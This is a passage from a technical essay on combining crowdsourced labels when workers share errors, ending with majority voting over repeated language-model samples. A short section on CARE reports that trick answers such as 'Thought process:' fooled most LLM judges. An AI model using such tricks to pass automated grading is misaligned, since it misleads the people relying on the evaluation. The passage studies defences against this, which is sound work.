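The quantity 2*p* − 1 is 1 for a worker who is always right, 0 for one who tosses a coin and −1 for one who is always wrong. Squaring it treats the always-right and always-wrong workers as equally useful, because a requester who recognised the always-wrong worker could reverse their answers. Average accuracy must still be above one half. Otherwise the requester could not distinguish a good crowd from one whose workers are wrong as often as the good crowd's are right, because both could produce the same answers.

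If every worker is right 70% of the time, *q* is 0.4², or 0.16. A crowd in which 16% of workers are always right and the rest guess at random has the same *q*.

Karger and colleagues estimate the workers' reliability and the correct answers together, using an algorithm that passes numbers back and forth between items and workers. Write *A*ᵢⱼ = 1 if worker *j* said "yes" to item *i* and −1 if they said "no". Each round calculates

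$$x_{i\to j}=\sum_{j'\neq j}A_{ij'}\,y_{j'\to i}\qquad\text{and then}\qquad y_{j\to i}=\sum_{i'\neq i}A_{i'j}\,x_{i'\to j}$$

Here *x* is a score for the item, which is positive if "yes" looks right, and *y* is a weight for the worker. An item's sum covers only the workers who labelled it, and a worker's sum covers only the items they labelled. The weights start at random values that average 1, so the first scores are roughly vote margins. Suppose a worker said "yes", "no" and "no" to three items with scores of 3, −2 and 1. They agreed with the first two scores and disagreed with the third, so their weight is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. A worker who mostly disagrees gets a negative weight, which reverses their answers.

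Each sum leaves out the worker's own answer to the item, so that this answer does not count as evidence of the worker's reliability. After several rounds, the algorithm adds up the weighted answers to each item and labels the item "yes" if the total is positive.

For a crowd in which everyone is right 70% of the time, 1/*q* is 6.25. If the requester accepts errors on 1% of items, log(1/*ε*) is the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6, and the formula gives 29 labels per item. But the formula omits the constants. Karger and colleagues prove that (32/*q*) log(2/*ε*) labels per item, or about 1,060, are sufficient on a large enough job, and that (1/2*q*) log(1/2*ε*), or about 12, are necessary for the least favourable crowd of the same quality. The formula is therefore better for comparing costs than for setting a budget. Halving *q* doubles the cost, while cutting errors from 1% to 0.1% raises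 it by half.

A majority vote of this crowd would need 31 labels per item to get the error rate below 1%, and weighting would not help because the workers are equally good. Weighting would help a lot in the mixed crowd, where a randomly chosen answer is right only 58% of the time and a majority vote needs about 200 labels. If we knew which workers were guessing, an ideal rule would need only 23, because it could err only when everyone who labelled an item was guessing. In crowds like this one, the number of labels a majority vote needs grows with 1/*q*² instead of 1/*q*.

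The algorithm can recognise good workers only if each of them labels enough items. In simulations with *ℓ* labels per item and *r* items per worker, weighting beat majority voting only when (*ℓ* − 1)(*r* − 1)*q*² was above 1. With a *q* of 0.16 and five labels per item, weighting therefore needs at least 11 items per worker. Karger and colleagues also had 28 Mechanical Turk workers make 50 colour comparisons. They estimated *q* at about 0.175, and the algorithm overtook the majority vote at around eight labels per item.

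The theory also implies that the cost of reaching a given accuracy depends on the price of a label divided by *q*, so a requester should buy from the crowd where that ratio is lowest. Workers who are right 90% of the time have a *q* of 0.64, which makes their labels worth four times as much as those of workers who are right 70% of the time.

### Where the proof needs independence

Karger and colleagues assume that workers' reliabilities are independent draws from one distribution, that a worker's answers depend only on that worker's reliability, *p*, and the correct answer, and that all items are equally difficult. Together, these assumptions rule out every kind of shared error that arises on particular items.

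The proof starts from one item and traces the workers who labelled it, the other items those workers labelled, the other workers on those items, and so on. In a large job with random assignment, these branches almost never overlap. Each worker's weighted answer therefore depends on a separate part of the data, and the item's final score is a sum of independent contributions. The score has the correct sign on average, and the chance that it has the wrong sign falls exponentially as the number of labels grows.

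If workers share errors, the contributions are not independent even when the branches never meet, because the workers at the start of every branch all labelled the same item.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that real items differ in difficulty and sketch a more general model. In that model, as in GLAD, difficulty can lower a competent worker's accuracy towards 50% but not below it, provided the worker has no bias towards "yes" or "no".

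### Spending more on harder items

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, allow difficulty to vary. Let *u* be the probability that an item looks like a "yes" to a worker. The worker then reports what they see with probability *p* and the opposite otherwise, so

$$P(\text{yes}) = u\,p+(1-u)(1-p)$$

An item's easiness is *λ* = (2*u* − 1)², where *u* is the fraction of workers to whom the item looks like a "yes". It is 1 if the item looks the same to every worker and 0 if the workers are evenly split. The number of labels an item needs is proportional to 1/*λ*.

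Suppose a third of items have an easiness of 1, a third of 1/4 and a third of 1/16. To reach the same error rate, they need labels in the ratio 1 to 4 to 16. A requester who fixes the redundancy in advance has to buy 16 units of labels for every item, or the hardest items will produce most of the errors. A requester who could match the redundancy to each item's difficulty would buy an average of seven units per item.

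The requester does not know the difficulties at first, so Khetan and Oh's scheme works in rounds. The requester buys a few labels for every item, runs the same message-passing algorithm, and finalises the items whose scores are far from zero. The remaining items get at least twice as many labels each time the scheme moves on to a harder group. In a simulation with these three difficulty levels, fixed redundancy needed 360 labels per item to reach an error rate of 0.2%, while the adaptive scheme needed 180.

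Karger and colleagues proved that adaptive assignment hardly helps with the least favourable crowd, and attributed this to requesters being unable to rehire good workers. Khetan and Oh attribute it to the assumption that all items are equally difficult. Both explanations can be right, because an adaptive scheme needs something to adapt to, which could be either workers who can be rehired or items that differ in difficulty.

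The proof for the adaptive scheme also assumes that the requester knows the crowd's quality and roughly how difficulty is distributed, and is given the exact average easiness of the remaining items after each round. In the simulation, Khetan and Oh estimated that average from the answers, and the scheme still worked well.

### The crowd's opinion as the correct answer

Khetan and Oh define an item's true label as the answer most of the crowd would give if every worker labelled it. Karger and colleagues offer the same definition as one way to justify their assumption that workers are right more often than not. They explain that the aim is then to learn the consensus without asking every worker to label every item.

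Under this definition, the theorems are about recovering the crowd's opinion cheaply. That may be all a requester wants. Both papers use the example of deciding whether an image is suitable for children, and a website that wants to follow its users' standards has no better authority than their opinion. But the crowd's opinion is not enough for a medical scan or a question about state capitals. If most workers think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, this definition treats their answer as correct, even though the capital is Harrisburg.

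Whether the crowd's opinion matches an outside standard is a separate question that needs evidence from the relevant domain. Karger and colleagues gathered 210 answers to each of ten colour comparisons, and the majority matched a standard measure of perceived colour difference every time. Most people see colours in much the same way, so this result is weak evidence about questions on which people hold false beliefs.

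Adaptive assignment can spend extra money making the requester more confident in a wrong answer. If 70% of workers would label an item wrongly, its easiness is 0.16, so the ideal allocation gives it about six times as many labels as an item that all workers would label the same way.

### A misconception that affects 5% of items

Suppose that on 95% of items, every worker is right 80% of the time. The other 5% involve a misconception held by 80% of workers, who always get these items wrong, while the remaining 20% always get them right. A randomly chosen answer is right 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of the time, well above one half.

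| Labels per item | Majority wrong if errors were independent at 77% accuracy | Majority wrong in this crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 13.4% | 14.4% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 10.2% |
| 11 | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| 21 | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| 101 | Nearly 0% | 5.0% |

Majority vote cannot reach an error rate of 1% at any budget. The budget formula still gives a finite answer because it has no term for the misconception.

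Learning which workers to trust makes matters slightly worse. Informed workers are right on 81% of items and misinformed workers on 76%, but an algorithm without gold labels can only compare workers with the consensus. Misinformed workers agree with the consensus on 81% of items, because they match it on every misleading one, while informed workers agree on 76%. The estimated accuracies are therefore the reverse of the true ones. The message-passing algorithm would give misinformed workers about a fifth more weight than informed workers, which raises the wrong answer's share of the vote on misleading items from 80% to about 83%.

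The requester might not notice. When *q* is unknown, Karger and colleagues suggest guessing a high value, having separate workers label every item a second time, and comparing the two sets of answers. If the sets differ on more than a small share of items, the requester halves the guess, which increases the number of labels, and tries again. With this crowd, the two sets would soon agree on almost every item, including the misleading ones, where both would be wrong.

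A requester who had gold labels for a random sample of 300 items would find about 15 of the consensus labels wrong, however many votes they bought. Karger and colleagues conclude that mixing gold questions into the job cannot change how the cost grows with the target accuracy, because their lower bound holds even for a requester who knows every worker's reliability exactly. This is correct in their model, where gold questions can reveal only workers' reliability. When workers share a misconception, gold questions can also reveal that the consensus is wrong.

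### Sharper results under the same assumption

Later work has replaced the loose constants with exact ones. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, prove that the lowest possible error rate with *n* labels per item behaves like *e*^(−*nI*) when *n* is large. For yes-or-no items and workers who are equally accurate on both answers, *I* is the average over workers of

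$$-\log\left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)$$

At 70% accuracy, *I* is 0.087, so each tenfold cut in errors eventually requires about 26 more labels per item. The jury formula gives a similar increase of 24, since the majority vote needs 31 labels to get the error rate below 1% and 55 to get it below 0.1%. The formula without constants would give an increase of 14.

Gao and colleagues also prove that majority voting achieves this rate only if all workers are equally able. A single update of the Dawid-Skene procedure achieves it even when workers differ in ability, if the update starts from good enough estimates of their confusion matrices. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) gives bounds that hold for any number of workers and items, which suit real jobs better than results that hold only in the limit. But all these results use the Dawid-Skene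 model, so they assume that errors are independent given the true answer. In the crowd with the misconception, the error rate would level off at 5% instead of falling exponentially towards zero as it does in the theorem.

Research on combining labels still usually starts by assuming that workers' answers are independent given the true label. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) builds on the exponential bounds to study whether combined labels treat groups equally. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) makes the same assumption in studying the probabilities that aggregation methods attach to their labels.

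*The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) examines when a requester can use the majority vote instead of a more elaborate method. It compares the majority vote with an ideal rule that uses the workers' true error rates and the true frequency of each answer. Suppose all workers have the same error rate on "yes" and "no" items, and it is below one half. Then the two rules always agree if and only if the error rate is lower than the share of items with the rarer answer.

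Suppose workers are wrong 20% of the time and the correct label is "yes" for 10% of items. The odds of "yes" are 1 to 9 before any votes, and a two-to-one vote for "yes" multiplies them by four. The probability of "yes" is then 31%, so the ideal rule labels the item "no" and the majority vote is not optimal. If the correct label were "yes" for 30% of items, the same vote would raise the probability of "yes" to 63%, and both rules would label the item "yes".

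A rule is "optimal" here if no other rule could get more out of the same votes under the model, which treats votes as independent given the true answer. Such a rule can still be inaccurate, and on real data other methods can beat the supposedly optimal rule. On a dataset of product listings, majority vote and the optimal rule were both right on 90.5% of items, while the Dawid-Skene model was right on 94.0%. Purificato and colleagues attribute such cases to their approximate estimates of workers' error rates. Differences between workers are another likely reason, since the researchers' version of the optimal rule gave every worker the same error rates.

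### Allowing some workers to share errors

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, drop the independence assumption for almost half of the workers. These workers can be wrong on any items they like and can coordinate perfectly. The method relies on how often pairs of workers agree. If two workers have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and the covariance of their error probabilities across items is *c*, they agree with probability

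$$1-e_1-e_2+2e_1e_2+2c$$

The requester can observe how often two workers agree, but not why. If they agree on 84% of items, they could be making independent errors about 9% of the time each, or errors with a covariance of 0.08 20% of the time each. Comparing them with other workers can distinguish these cases if enough of those others err independently.

Kleindessner and Awasthi prove a guarantee that requires at least two more than half of the workers, so 12 out of 20, to have an error rate below one half that is the same for every item. The requester does not need to know which workers these are. If exactly half of the workers meet this condition, the same agreement rates can be consistent with either half being the reliable one.

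This protects a requester against a large group of colluders, but not against a common misconception. In the crowd with the 5% problem, nobody meets the condition, because every worker's accuracy on the misleading items differs from their accuracy on the others. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes a method that can in principle cope even when adversaries are more than half of the crowd. But the honest workers must follow the Dawid-Skene model, which rules out most misconceptions that honest people share.

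The requester needs information from outside the crowd to overrule a majority that shares a mistake. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, show that a small amount of such information may be enough to choose between groups of workers. In their setting, workers rate the quality of items, and the requester wants to select the best ones. The reliable workers may be a minority, and the others can give any ratings. The requester also rates a few randomly chosen items.

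Without those ratings, a reliable minority would be impossible to identify. Dishonest workers could form a group that behaves like the reliable one, except that it swaps the ratings of good and bad items. Both groups would look equally consistent, so identifying the reliable one would require an outside check.

The algorithm first looks for large groups of workers who rank the items similarly. If a fifth of workers are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The requester then keeps the group whose choices best match the requester's own ratings. Because any two workers have usually rated few of the same items, the algorithm finds the groups by fitting a simple overall pattern to all the ratings instead of comparing workers in pairs.

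The conditions on the reliable workers are fairly mild. These workers can be harsher or more lenient than the requester and can find some items harder than others, but they must broadly agree with the requester about which items are better. For any given item, their errors must also be independent of one another. In the crowd with the misconception, the informed 20% would qualify as the reliable group, and the other 80% could share any mistake. If everyone held the misconception, there would be no reliable group.

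The number of items the requester and each worker must rate does not grow with the size of the dataset, provided the number of workers does, but it can be very large. Let *α* be the share of reliable workers, *β* the share of items the requester wants to select, and *ε* the loss of average quality they will accept. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the requester must rate 1/(*βε*²) items and each worker 1/(*βα*³*ε*⁴). If *α* and *β* are one half and *ε* is 10%, these come to 200 items for the requester and 160,000 for each worker. Steinhardt and colleagues think the workers' number could probably be reduced, but that the requester's is close to the minimum. Correcting a misconception that affects 5% of items would need a much smaller *ε*. At 1%, the requester would have to rate about 20,000 items, which would save work only on a very large dataset.

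## Aggregation methods and task designs that allow for shared errors

Shared errors often leave patterns in the votes that independent errors would rarely produce. Several aggregation methods use these patterns to give dependent workers less weight or to overrule a mistaken majority. But when nearly everyone makes the same mistake, the votes look the same as they would if nearly everyone were right, so the requester needs information from another source.

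### Hidden subtypes of items

Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, present a model called EBCC, short for enhanced Bayesian classifier combination. Like the Dawid-Skene model, it estimates how each worker answers items in each category, but it also splits every category into hidden subtypes. Workers err independently within a subtype. If *k* is the true answer, the probability of a set of votes is

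$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid k)=\sum_m \pi_{km}\prod_j v_{jkm}(y_j)$$

Here *π*ₖₘ is the share of category *k* that belongs to subtype *m*, and *v*ⱼₖₘ(*y*ⱼ) is the probability that worker *j* gives the answer *y*ⱼ to an item of that subtype.

Suppose the "yes" items in a job are like those in the earlier example, where workers are right 90% of the time on four fifths of items and 30% of the time on the rest. Treating the two kinds as an easy and a hard subtype reproduces the correlation between workers' errors.

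Subtypes can change the final label. Suppose that "yes" and "no" items are equally common, that workers wrongly say "yes" to 5% of "no" items, and that three out of ten workers say "yes" to an item. The Dawid-Skene model uses the average accuracy of 78% for every "yes" item and gives "yes" a probability of 12%. A model with subtypes gives 84%. Three "yes" votes are unusual for a "no" item but typical of a hard "yes" item, so the model with subtypes labels the item "yes" despite the seven-to-three majority for "no".

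The formula also keeps the number of estimates manageable. Ten workers can answer a yes-or-no item in 1,024 ways, and the table of probabilities for these combinations is called a tensor. *Leveraging Instance Features for Label Aggregation in Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) explains that EBCC approximates this table by adding up a few simpler ones, in each of which the workers are independent. For a crowd of 200, a model with a separate link between every pair of workers would need 19,900 links, while EBCC with ten subtypes per category needs 20 probabilities per worker, or 4,000 in all. If a worker skips an item, their factor drops out of the product.

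Li and colleagues fit the model with a fast approximation to Bayesian inference that alternates between estimating each item's category and subtype, and re-estimating how common the subtypes are and how each worker answers them. On 17 real datasets, EBCC had the highest mean accuracy of the ten methods they compared, though a simpler method may still do better on a particular job. In *Truth Inference at Scale*, Li and colleagues had found that most aggregation models do worse than a majority vote when items have many labels and most workers are good.

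The votes can show that a subtype exists without showing its correct answer. In the example, items would form three clusters, with about 90%, 30% and 5% "yes" votes. The votes would fit equally well whether the middle cluster was treated as hard "yes" items or hard "no" items. Gold labels, prior assumptions or the procedure's starting values have to determine its category.

### Groups of similar or dependent workers

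Workers can resemble one another without sharing errors. *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2014) introduces CommunityBCC, a model in which each worker belongs to a community whose members have similar confusion matrices. One community might consist of reliable workers, another of people who answer at random, and a third of people who give extreme ratings. This grouping is useful because most workers label only a few items. After three answers from a new worker, the model can estimate their reliability from the community they seem to belong to.

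CommunityBCC still treats errors as independent given the true answer. If two members of a community each get 20% of "yes" items wrong, it predicts that both will be wrong on 4% of them, even if they always miss the same ones. Venanzi and colleagues report that it was 8% more accurate on average than existing methods with the same number of labels. This gain came from better estimates of individual workers' reliability.

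Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, look for workers who depend on the same hidden source, such as a teacher. Score a "yes" as 1 and a "no" as −1, and suppose that half the correct answers are "yes" and that workers are equally accurate on both kinds of item. If workers *i* and *j* err independently, the covariance of their votes is

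$$r_{ij}=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

The votes of two independent workers with 80% accuracy have a covariance of 0.36. If two workers instead follow a source that is right 90% of the time, and each repeats its answer 87.5% of the time, they are still 80% accurate, but the covariance between their votes is 0.56. Two independent workers with 87.5% accuracy would produce the same figure, but their covariance with each of the other workers would then be 0.45. The observed covariance with the other workers is 0.36, so a shared source is the better explanation.

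To detect such pairs, Jaffe and colleagues compare each pair *i* and *j* with every other pair *k* and *l*, using the quantity

$$r_{ij}r_{kl}-r_{il}r_{kj}$$

This is zero if all four workers are independent and about 0.07 if only *i* and *j* share the source in the example. Jaffe and colleagues add up the absolute values and sort workers with high totals into groups. They then estimate what each group's hidden source would have answered and combine those estimates instead of the individual votes, so ten workers who repeat one teacher's opinions count roughly as one voter.

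Jaffe and colleagues tested the method on computer programs that identify cancer mutations in DNA. Laboratories around the world had built more than 100 of these programs. The errors below are averages of the error rates on real mutations and on other items:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Model that assumes independence | Model with hidden sources | Best single program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
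| 2 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.5% |

The independence model made no fewer errors when it was given every program's true accuracy, so its disadvantage came from ignoring dependence rather than from poor estimates of the programs' accuracy. On the second dataset, the best single program beat every combination, but a requester without gold labels would not know which program that was.

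In simulations with 20 voters, the method came close to the best possible result when up to six voters shared a source, but it increasingly failed to identify the members of larger groups. Traganitis and Giannakis (2022), in *Identifying dependent annotators in crowdsourcing*, also find groups from how pairs of workers' answers vary together, but allow more than two answer options. Their tests on simulated and real data were preliminary.

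### Evidence from the item and biases shared by AI judges

The items themselves can provide evidence missing from the votes. *Max-MIG* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of medical images labelled by five experts from one hospital, 50 from a second and five from a third. Junior doctors who trained under the same senior doctor make similar mistakes, so a majority vote mostly reflects the opinion of the second hospital's senior doctor.

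Max-MIG trains two programs together, one that predicts the diagnosis from the image and one that predicts it from a weighted combination of the experts' votes. Training rewards the programs when their predictions for the same image match and penalises them when their predictions for different images match. Without the penalty, both could score well by calling every image benign.

Max-MIG then combines the two predictions by multiplying their probabilities for each diagnosis, dividing by how common the diagnosis is, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose 20% of images show a malignant growth, and the programs give one image a 70% and a 60% chance of being malignant. The result is 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 2.1 for "malignant" and 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.15 for "benign". After rescaling, the probability of malignancy is 93%, which is higher than either prediction because both are far above the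 usual rate of 20%.

Cao and colleagues allow almost any dependence between experts if some independent experts together supply all the useful information in the votes. But they assume that the image and the experts' votes are independent given the true diagnosis. Misleading images violate this assumption. If a harmless scar looks malignant to most doctors, the program that classifies images can learn to make the same mistake, and then it and the program that combines votes will agree on the wrong answer.

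*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models biases that language models may share when they judge other models' answers, such as a preference for long or well-formatted ones. It treats each judge's score as a result of both the answer's true quality and these confounders, which affect several judges' scores but are not part of quality.

One version of CARE starts from the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix, which shows which judges remain related when the other judges' scores are held fixed. CARE writes this inverse as *S* − *L*, where *S* contains direct links between a few judges and *L* contains a small number of patterns that affect many judges. It assumes that the strongest pattern in *L* is quality and treats the rest as confounders. If the judges agreed more about length than about quality, CARE would use length as its measure of quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using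 a small set of human ratings when this is a risk.

A second version, for judgements with a few possible values, divides the judges into three groups that seem independent of one another given quality and the confounders. It then analyses how the three groups' scores vary together, which can separate hidden factors that pairwise comparisons cannot.

Zhao and colleagues compared these methods on 12 benchmarks, using 11 to 20 models as judges. On the six that asked for numerical scores, the first version's errors averaged 13% smaller than the majority vote's. On the other six, the second version always beat the majority vote, by 3 to 21 percentage points, while the Dawid-Skene model fell 15 points below the majority vote on two of them. The first version did worse than the majority vote on three of these six, so a requester would need some gold labels to choose between the versions.

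CARE also reduced the effect of some deliberate tricks. When the "answer" to a question was just the words "Thought process:", a majority of judges accepted it as correct 67% of the time, and CARE never did. When the answer was "Step by step", the majority accepted it 57% of the time and CARE 39%.

| Method | Shared errors it can represent | Assumption that points to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
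| EBCC | Errors on hidden subtypes of items | Prior assumptions or starting values link each subtype to an answer |
| CommunityBCC | None, only similar error rates | Errors are independent given the true answer |
| Hidden sources | Errors within groups of workers | The groups' sources err independently of one another |
| Max-MIG | Almost any errors unrelated to the item's content | The content and the votes are related only through the true answer |
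| CARE | Biases that affect many judges | Quality causes the strongest shared pattern |

### When two explanations fit the same votes

All these methods need an assumption because votes alone cannot distinguish the truth from an error that everyone shares. Suppose three workers each judge whether 10,000 photographs show a quill. In one explanation of their votes, 5,000 photographs show a quill, and workers are right 90% of the time and err independently. In the other, only 4,000 show a quill, and another 1,000 show a feather boa that workers mistake for one. Workers say "yes" to 90% of the quill and boa photographs and to 10% of the rest, so both explanations predict the same votes.

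| "Yes" votes | Photographs | Quills if errors are independent | Quills if workers mistake boas for quills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,650 | 3,645 | 2,916 |
| 2 | 1,350 | 1,215 | 972 |
| 1 | 1,350 | 135 | 108 |
| 0 | 3,650 | 5 | 4 |

The requester sees only the first two columns, which are the same under both explanations. But the majority is wrong on 2.8% of photographs under the first explanation and on 12.2% under the second. Any method that uses only the votes must produce the same labels in both cases, and it can favor one explanation only by assuming it.

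More votes do not help, because both explanations predict the same result for any number of workers. Jaffe and colleagues note a version of this problem in their model. If all workers depend on one hidden source, that source can stand in for the truth, and the model becomes the same as Dawid and Skene's.

A minority of workers who recognise feather boas would disagree with the others on the same photographs. This pattern in the votes could reveal that there are two groups, but not which group is right, although the surprisingly popular rule may help to determine that.

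### Audits of unanimous items and targeted gold questions

Requesters often send only disputed items to an expert. In the quill example, reviewing the 2,700 photographs with split votes would correct 96% of the majority's mistakes if errors are independent. If workers mistake boas for quills, it would correct only 40%, because most of the mistakes are then unanimous.

An expert should therefore also check a random sample of unanimous items, without seeing the crowd's answer. In a sample of 300, the expert would find about 30 errors if workers shared the mistake and probably none if their errors were independent. Finding no errors in 300 would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of unanimous labels are wrong. This assumes that the expert does not share the misconception.

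Suppose an expert review costs $2 per photograph and a worker's vote costs 5 cents. The audit would cost $600, and two more votes on every photograph would cost $1,000. If workers shared the mistake, those extra votes would reduce the majority's error rate only from 12.2% to 10.7%. The audit doesn't correct the other labels, but it shows what went wrong. The requester could then add "feather boa" as an option and buy three new votes on each of the 5,000 photographs labelled as quills, for $750.

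Once a requester suspects a particular mistake, they can write gold questions about it. Random gold questions may miss it. If a misconception affects 5% of items, a random set of 50 will contain two or three such items on average and has an 8% chance of containing none. Targeted questions measure the mistake directly, but they overrepresent difficult items, so a requester should not use them to estimate accuracy on the whole job.

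Targeted questions can also identify workers who know the answer. In the earlier crowd, where 80% of workers shared a misconception about 5% of items, a majority vote of eleven workers was wrong on 6.0% of all items. Using only workers without the misconception would cut this to 1.1%, but the requester would have to test about five workers for each one kept. Several questions are safer than one, because half of guessers will pass a single yes-or-no question but only 3% will pass five.

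If almost every worker fails, the requester should check the instructions before rejecting anyone. Giving separate groups of workers different versions of the instructions can show whether rewording would remove the mistake.

### Reasons, simpler questions and different training

Asking workers to explain their answers can show how much evidence supports a vote. If ten people choose Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania and all give its size as the reason, their votes are all based on one fact. One person who writes that the state legislature meets in Harrisburg gives the requester a claim to check. Explanations take extra time to write and read, so a requester might ask for them on only a small sample that includes unanimous items.

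Another option is to give workers different questions. Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney (2013), in *Reliable Crowdsourcing for Multi-Class Labeling using Coding Theory*, use the example of sorting photographs of dogs into four breeds. Workers who can't recognise the breeds can still say whether a dog is small or large, or whether its nose is snub or long:

| Breed | Small? | Snub nose? |
|---|---|---|
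| Pekingese | Yes | Yes |
| Mastiff | No | Yes |
| Maltese | Yes | No |
| Saluki | No | No |

The requester picks the breed whose expected answers conflict with the fewest of the workers' answers. Suppose three workers judge the size and say "small", "small" and "large", and three others all say that the nose is snub. One answer conflicts with "Pekingese", two with "Mastiff", four with "Maltese" and five with "Saluki".

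Workers can't confuse the names of breeds here, because no question mentions a breed. But a shared mistake about size would still cause every Pekingese to be labeled a mastiff. To label breeds correctly despite a shared mistake on any one question, the requester needs enough questions that the correct answers for any two breeds differ on at least three of them. The requester should also assign the same number of workers to each question.

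In the models that Vempaty and colleagues analysed, varying the questions improved accuracy, but accuracy was still lower when workers shared sources of information. The advantage over a majority vote was larger when workers' observations were independent, so simpler questions do not remove the need for independent evidence.

Recruiting people with different training can help supply that evidence. Suppose the error correlation is 0.3 between workers with the same training and 0.1 between workers with different training. Ten workers with the same training give 2.7 effective votes, while five workers from each of two types of training give 3.7. Workers with the same training could not give more than 3.3 effective votes, however many were recruited.

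The DNA programs show a similar benefit. Jaffe and colleagues also took a majority vote of just five programs. Choosing the five that seemed most accurate under the independence model gave error rates of 2.3%, 4.1% and 2.9% on the three datasets. Choosing accurate programs from five different groups reduced these to 2.0%, 2.8% and 2.5%, which was also better than a majority vote of all the programs. The same approach may work for people, but a requester should first use gold labels to compare the accuracy of workers from each background, since a second group that is much less accurate can add more error than its independence removes.

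## Repeated samples from one AI model

A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question on different runs. A developer can therefore ask one model a question many times and keep the most common answer. The runs resemble workers with identical training. They share the same instructions, facts and misconceptions, and differ only in their random choices.

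If each run of the model starts afresh from the same prompt, no run can affect another, so the samples are independent given the question. In this respect they fit the theory of voting better than people's answers do. But the model has the same probability of giving each possible answer in every run. Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of these probabilities but does not change them. With enough samples, the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give to that question, whether it is right or wrong.

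### A question with a popular wrong answer

Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer to a question 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time. The other 25% of its answers are wrong answers that never repeat. The table compares this question with one that the model also gets right 35% of the time, but on which it never gives the same wrong answer twice. Ties are broken at random.

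| Samples | Vote right, one wrong answer at 40% | Vote right, no wrong answer repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 3 | 37.4% | 43.0% |
| 5 | 43.0% | 63.4% |
| 7 | 43.7% | 79.3% |
| 11 | 42.4% | 94.4% |
| 21 | 39.6% | 99.9% |
| 101 | 28.1% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,001 | 3.4% | Nearly 100% |
| No limit | 0% | 100% |

On the first question, the vote's accuracy rises until about seven samples, then falls slowly toward zero. It rises at first because a few samples are enough to eliminate the scattered answers, leaving only the two answers that repeat. After that, the wrong answer's five-point lead matters more. The vote becomes less accurate than a single sample only at around 45 samples.

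If the model gave the right answer 40% of the time and a wrong one 35%, a vote over 1,001 samples would be right 96.6% of the time. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves a minimum accuracy for the vote when the right answer is the most likely one. Its main guarantee applies only above *K*/Δ² samples, where *K* is the number of possible answers and Δ is the right answer's lead over the runner-up. With four options and a five-point lead, the threshold is 1,600 samples.

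### Where self-consistency works

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this kind of voting in 2022 under the name self-consistency. They had a model write out its reasoning several times and kept the most common final answer. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues report in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that self-consistency raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, without further training.

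Arbuzov and colleagues attribute the gain to the way reasoning goes wrong. A model can make a calculation error at many points and reach many different wrong numbers, while correct reasoning always reaches the same number. A model that lacks a fact tends to fail the same way every time. They therefore expect voting to help with reasoning but not with recalling knowledge. Their paper brings together other people's results, and they concede that they cannot tell in advance which kind of error a question will produce.

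Most sets of questions contain both kinds. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reported that accuracy can rise and then fall as a system makes more calls to a model, and attributed this to a mixture of easy and hard questions. The cause is the same as in the crowd whose accuracy peaked at five votes. The paper also showed how to estimate the best number of calls from a small set of questions.

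### How often voting backfires on hard science questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, counted the questions on which voting lowers accuracy, comparing a single sample with a vote over 64. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each answered every question in GPQA Diamond at least 64 times. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

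Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Bahuguna used 47 of the questions to form the hypotheses, then registered a prediction that the rate would be at least 33% before analysing the other 151. On those 151, the rate was 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because the count of backfires includes any loss, however small. If a model gives the right answer in 10% of samples, a vote over 64 will almost never choose it, and the question counts as a loss of ten points. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of questions, and almost all of these had to count as backfires unless the model never gave the right answer. A few large gains, of up to 66 points for Qwen, outweighed the many losses.

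Agreement between samples was a poor guide to which votes to trust. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, their answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama, the figure was 28.6%, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing and lower than its accuracy on the questions where its samples agreed least. Taking eight samples first, and running the full vote only if fewer than 75% of them agreed, reduced the number of samples by about a third but did not improve accuracy.

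Neither model was trained to reason at length, and Llama was barely better than chance, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Bahuguna cites evidence that agreement can mislead with those systems too. On a set of financial questions, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten correctly, but 60% of the errors came with at least 80% agreement across reworded versions of the same question.

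### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

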